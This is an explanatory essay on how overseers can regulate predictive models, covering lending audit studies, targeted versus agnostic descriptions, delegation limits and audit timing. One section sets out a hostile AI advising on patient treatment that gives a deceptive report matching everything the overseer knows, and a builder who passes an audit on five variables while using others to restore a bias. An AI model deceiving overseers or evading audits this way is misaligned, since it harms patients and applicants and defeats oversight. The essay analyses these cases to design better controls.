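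Let B(x) be the builder's ideal prediction for a person with characteristics x, and O(x) the overseer's. If the overseer measures its loss by squared error, then its loss is the average of

- (O − the best linear fit to O)² if it allows only simple models
- ((B − O) − the best linear fit to B − O)² if it allows complex models and regulates their descriptions.

Full transparency is therefore better only if the overseer's ideal model is easier to describe simply than the disagreement between the two. Blattner and colleagues put this less formally in their 2024 revision, concluding that requiring simple models is inefficient if misalignment is limited and complex models perform sufficiently better.

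One of their examples is a lender whose model predicts repayment from past defaults and home-equity credit lines (loans secured on a house). A credit line is a good sign in normal times but a bad one in a downturn, and the regulator is worried about a downturn. Suppose that half of applicants have defaulted before, that half of both defaulters and non-defaulters have a credit line, and that the regulator can understand only one variable. The table shows the predicted chance of repayment.

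| Applicant | Lender's ideal | Regulator's ideal | Simple model using past defaults | Complex model, regulated on credit lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No default, no credit line | 85% | 95% | 90% | 95% |
| No default, credit line | 95% | 85% | 90% | 85% |
| Past default, no credit line | 55% | 65% | 60% | 65% |
| Past default, credit line | 65% | 55% | 60% | 55% |

The lender's ideal model is 10 points away from the regulator's for every applicant, so its average squared error is 100. The simple model is 5 points away, for an average of 25. Regulating the complex model's use of credit lines removes the error completely, because the lender and regulator already agree about past defaults.

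The answer depends heavily on which description of the model the regulator uses. Past defaults explain 90% of the variation in the lender's predictions, so a tool designed to summarise the model would describe it in terms of past defaults. Regulating that description would change nothing, and the regulator would do better to insist on the simple model. Blattner and colleagues call a description "agnostic" if it captures as much of the model as possible, and "targeted" if it focuses on where the builder and the overseer are likely to want different things.

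Sometimes the builder and the overseer agree on each person's risk but care about different people. For example, the company that builds a medical test may care about its average customer, while a hospital cares about its own patients. In the theoretical model, the hospital has no reason to restrict the company, because a fully flexible model gives the best prediction for every kind of patient, while a simple one has to compromise between them. But this result doesn't account for limited data. A real model may predict badly for patients who are rare in the company's records, as the random forest did for unfamiliar lotteries.

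### The lending study

Blattner and colleagues tested their theory on American credit records. They trained boosted trees on more than 500 features of over 200,000 borrowers to predict who would repay a new credit card, then checked the predictions on other borrowers. Their simple model was a linear regression with five variables. The regulator in this test wanted to reduce the difference in predicted repayment between minority and other applicants. The approval gap below is the difference between the two groups' approval rates if the lender accepts everyone whose predicted chance of repayment is at least 85%.

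| Model | Approval gap (percentage points) | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Complex, unregulated | 4.5 | 0.0934 |
| Complex, agnostic description | 0.9 | 0.1025 |
| Complex, targeted description | about 0 | 0.1031 |
| Simple, lender's choice | 1.8 | 0.1103 |
| Simple, regulator's choice | 1.0 | 0.1142 |

The targeted description nearly eliminated the gap and raised the prediction error by about 10%. The simple models raised the error by 18% to 22% and left a larger gap. The agnostic description focused on records of missed payments, which predict default. The targeted one included features such as average credit limit, which differ more between the groups.

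The introduction to the 2023 version states that the simple model reduced the gap by only 1.0 percentage point, but the detailed results show that the gap fell by about 3.5 points, to 1.0 point, under the regulator's preferred simple model. Simple models therefore improved fairness much more than the introduction suggests, though the targeted description still did better on both measures in the table.

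The result also depends on the 85% cut-off. Under the targeted description, the average predicted chance of repayment still differed by 4.0 points between the groups, versus 3.5 under the regulator's simple model. A lender that used a different cut-off, or set interest rates by the score, might therefore still treat the groups differently.

The study is a weak test of interpretable models in general, because most of the simple model's extra error came from using only five variables. A linear model with all the variables had an error of 0.0959, 3% above the boosted trees. That model has more than 500 weights, so it is hard to read, but an explainable boosting machine with a few dozen curves, which the study did not include, might have come close to the same accuracy. A regression using only a commercial credit score had an error of 0.1031, the same as the complex model with the targeted description.

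In a second test, the regulator cared only about a recession. The researchers assumed that 50,000 people whose card applications had recently been rejected would all repay in good times and all default in a recession. The targeted description had an error of 0.1555 in the recession, barely better than the agnostic description's 0.1564, because the features that predicted default in ordinary times were similar to those that identified the people at risk in a recession.

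An overseer can apply the break-even rule to these figures by using prediction error as the loss and assigning no value to the audit. The regulator's simple model had 0.0401 more error than the unregulated model in good times and only 0.0026 less in the recession, so it would be worth using only if the chance of a recession were above about 94%. The complex model with the targeted description had 0.0314 more error in good times and 0.0223 less in the recession, which lowers the threshold to about 58%. Both thresholds are far above the 20% weight that the researchers assumed the lender puts on a recession, so the lender would not accept these rules voluntarily. A bank would still need to convert the errors into money, because approving someone who defaults may cost far more than rejecting someone who would have repaid.

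### When the overseer doesn't know where the disagreement lies

A targeted audit can miss a disagreement that the overseer failed to anticipate. *Regulating Algorithms* (Gillis, Nelson and Spiess, 2025) gives the example of a lender that could choose a risky, conservative or imprecise policy. The risky and conservative policies behave alike for most applicants, so a description of overall behaviour might separate only the imprecise policy from the other two. But the lender and regulator disagree about whether to be risky or conservative, and the regulator could not tell from that description which of the two the lender had chosen.

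An overseer who cannot name the relevant variables may still recognise a bad decision. Gillis and colleagues discuss running the model on selected test cases, including hypothetical ones, and judging the results. This may be a better way to find a disagreement that involves many variables but shows up clearly in a few examples, though the overseer has to choose the right cases.

Gillis and colleagues say that requiring a simple model can make sense when the misalignment is particularly severe, when the loss from using a simple model is small, or when the regulator cannot observe the training data and has little idea what the builder will learn from it. They suggest that worries about AI as an existential risk often reflect some combination of these conditions.

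The size of the disagreement matters less if the overseer limits what the model decides. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian et al., 2025) proves that trusting an agent with every possible decision requires near-perfect alignment, but that delegating particular kinds of decision can make sense despite significant misalignment. Suppose that in every 100 decisions, a complex model gets ten more right than a simple one, and each of those ten is worth €1,000 to the overseer. In two others, the complex model serves its builder at the overseer's expense. If each of those two costs the overseer €3,000, the complex model leaves the overseer €4,000 better off than the simple one. If each costs €50,000, it leaves the overseer €90,000 worse off. The same model could therefore be acceptable for scheduling repairs and unacceptable for approving safety exemptions.

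### When someone hides the disagreement

The lender in Blattner and colleagues' model wants accurate predictions and does not want to treat minority applicants worse. A builder who did want to could satisfy the rule on the five audited variables and use other variables to restore the gap in approval rates. An auditor who knew applicants' groups could catch this by measuring that gap directly. But Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that testing a model from the outside cannot establish what its developers intended.

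Deception is harder to catch when the overseer doesn't know the right answers. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) considers an AI that advises on which patients to treat. The overseer knows that 40 in every 100 patients need a risky treatment, but not which ones. Treating a patient who needs it scores 1, and treating one who doesn't scores −1. The overseer gives the AI new information, such as a test result, that divides every 100 patients into groups of 40 and 60.

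Suppose the group of 40 contains exactly the patients who need treatment. A helpful AI reports this, and the overseer gains 40. A hostile AI reports that nobody in the group of 40 needs treatment and that two-thirds of the group of 60 do. Two-thirds of 60 is 40, so the report matches everything the overseer knows. The overseer treats all 60 and loses 60, because none of them needed treatment.

The overseer can limit the damage by giving the AI less information. If the test result singles out slightly fewer than 20 patients, the AI cannot persuade the overseer to treat the other 80 or so. Treating them would look worthwhile only if at least half of them needed it, which would be more than 40 people, and the overseer knows that only 40 patients need treatment. A hostile AI can then cause fewer than 20 wrong treatments, and a helpful one can lead to nearly 20 right ones. The table gives the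 average gain per 100 patients when the information is as useful as possible.

| Chance that the AI is hostile | Full information | Just under 20 patients singled out | No information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20 | 12 | 0 |
| 40% | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 60% | −20 | −4 | 0 |

Full information is best if the chance that the AI is hostile is below one-third, and no information is best if it is above one-half. Between one-third and one-half, the overseer should cap the AI's influence. If fewer than a third of patients need the treatment, this middle range disappears and the overseer should switch directly from full information to none at one-half. An overseer who refuses to risk more than ten wrong treatments in 100 can still set a cap at that level.

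These assumptions are extreme, because the hostile AI has the correct information and a goal exactly opposite to the overseer's, whereas most companies' goals differ only slightly from the overseer's. The overseer also never checks the patients afterwards, although a run of failed treatments would soon expose the lie. But the cap, like a daily limit on an agent's payments, works even if nobody detects the deception.

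### When errors cannot be reversed

The break-even threshold depends on how quickly an overseer can correct a failure. In the bank example, the readable model saves €18 million over a year of recession. If the bank could notice the black box failing and replace it within a month, the saving might be only €1.5 million, and the threshold without an audit would rise from 10% to 57%. If the black box could do permanent damage worth €198 million, the threshold would fall to 1%. An average may also understate the danger, because a bank that fails in a recession has no later good years to make up the loss.

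Irreversible errors also affect when the overseer should audit. Gillis and colleagues compare several kinds of rule using the example of a lender that always prefers to lend freely. The regulator prefers this too, except when the data show that a downturn is certain, which happens a quarter of the time. When the data look good, there is still a one-in-three chance of a downturn. In the table, c is the cost of checking whether the lender made a reasonable choice given its data.

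| Rule | Regulator's average payoff | Lender's average profit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 4 |
| Only conservative lending allowed | 2 | 2.5 |
| Heavy penalty after any bad outcome | 2 | 2.5 |
| Audit before release | 2.75 − c | 3.75 |
| Audit only after a bad outcome | 2.75 − c/4 | 3.75 |

The blanket restriction and the heavy penalty both make the lender conservative even when the data look good. An audit avoids this by punishing bad decisions but not bad luck. Auditing only after a bad outcome is cheaper because the threat of an audit deters bad decisions, and the regulator has to audit only a quarter of the time.

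That threat may not deter a lender that expects to be bankrupt by then. If c is 0.4, an audit before release gives the regulator 2.35 and an audit after a bad outcome gives 2.65. Lenders that ignored the threat would lend freely into certain downturns, so the regulator would lose the benefit of their restraint and have to pay for more audits. If more than about 35% of lenders did this, auditing before release would become the better policy. That percentage would be lower if the harm lasted longer.

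An audit before release may be inconclusive, so the overseer must also decide who bears the burden of proof. Cen and Alur treat an audit as a statistical test whose starting assumption acts as a legal presumption. Suppose a rule limits the approval gap between two groups to 5 points. An auditor tests 1,000 applicants from each group, and the model approves about 80% of them. If the measured gap is 3 points, the true gap could plausibly be from zero to 6.5 points, so neither the auditor nor the builder can prove whether the model complies.

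The builder can release the model if the law presumes that it complies, but has to collect more evidence if the law presumes that it doesn't. With 20,000 applicants from each group, the same measured gap would put the true gap between about 2.2 and 3.8 points, which would be enough to approve the model. Requiring this proof delays a good model only until the evidence arrives, whereas some of the harm from releasing a bad model may be permanent.
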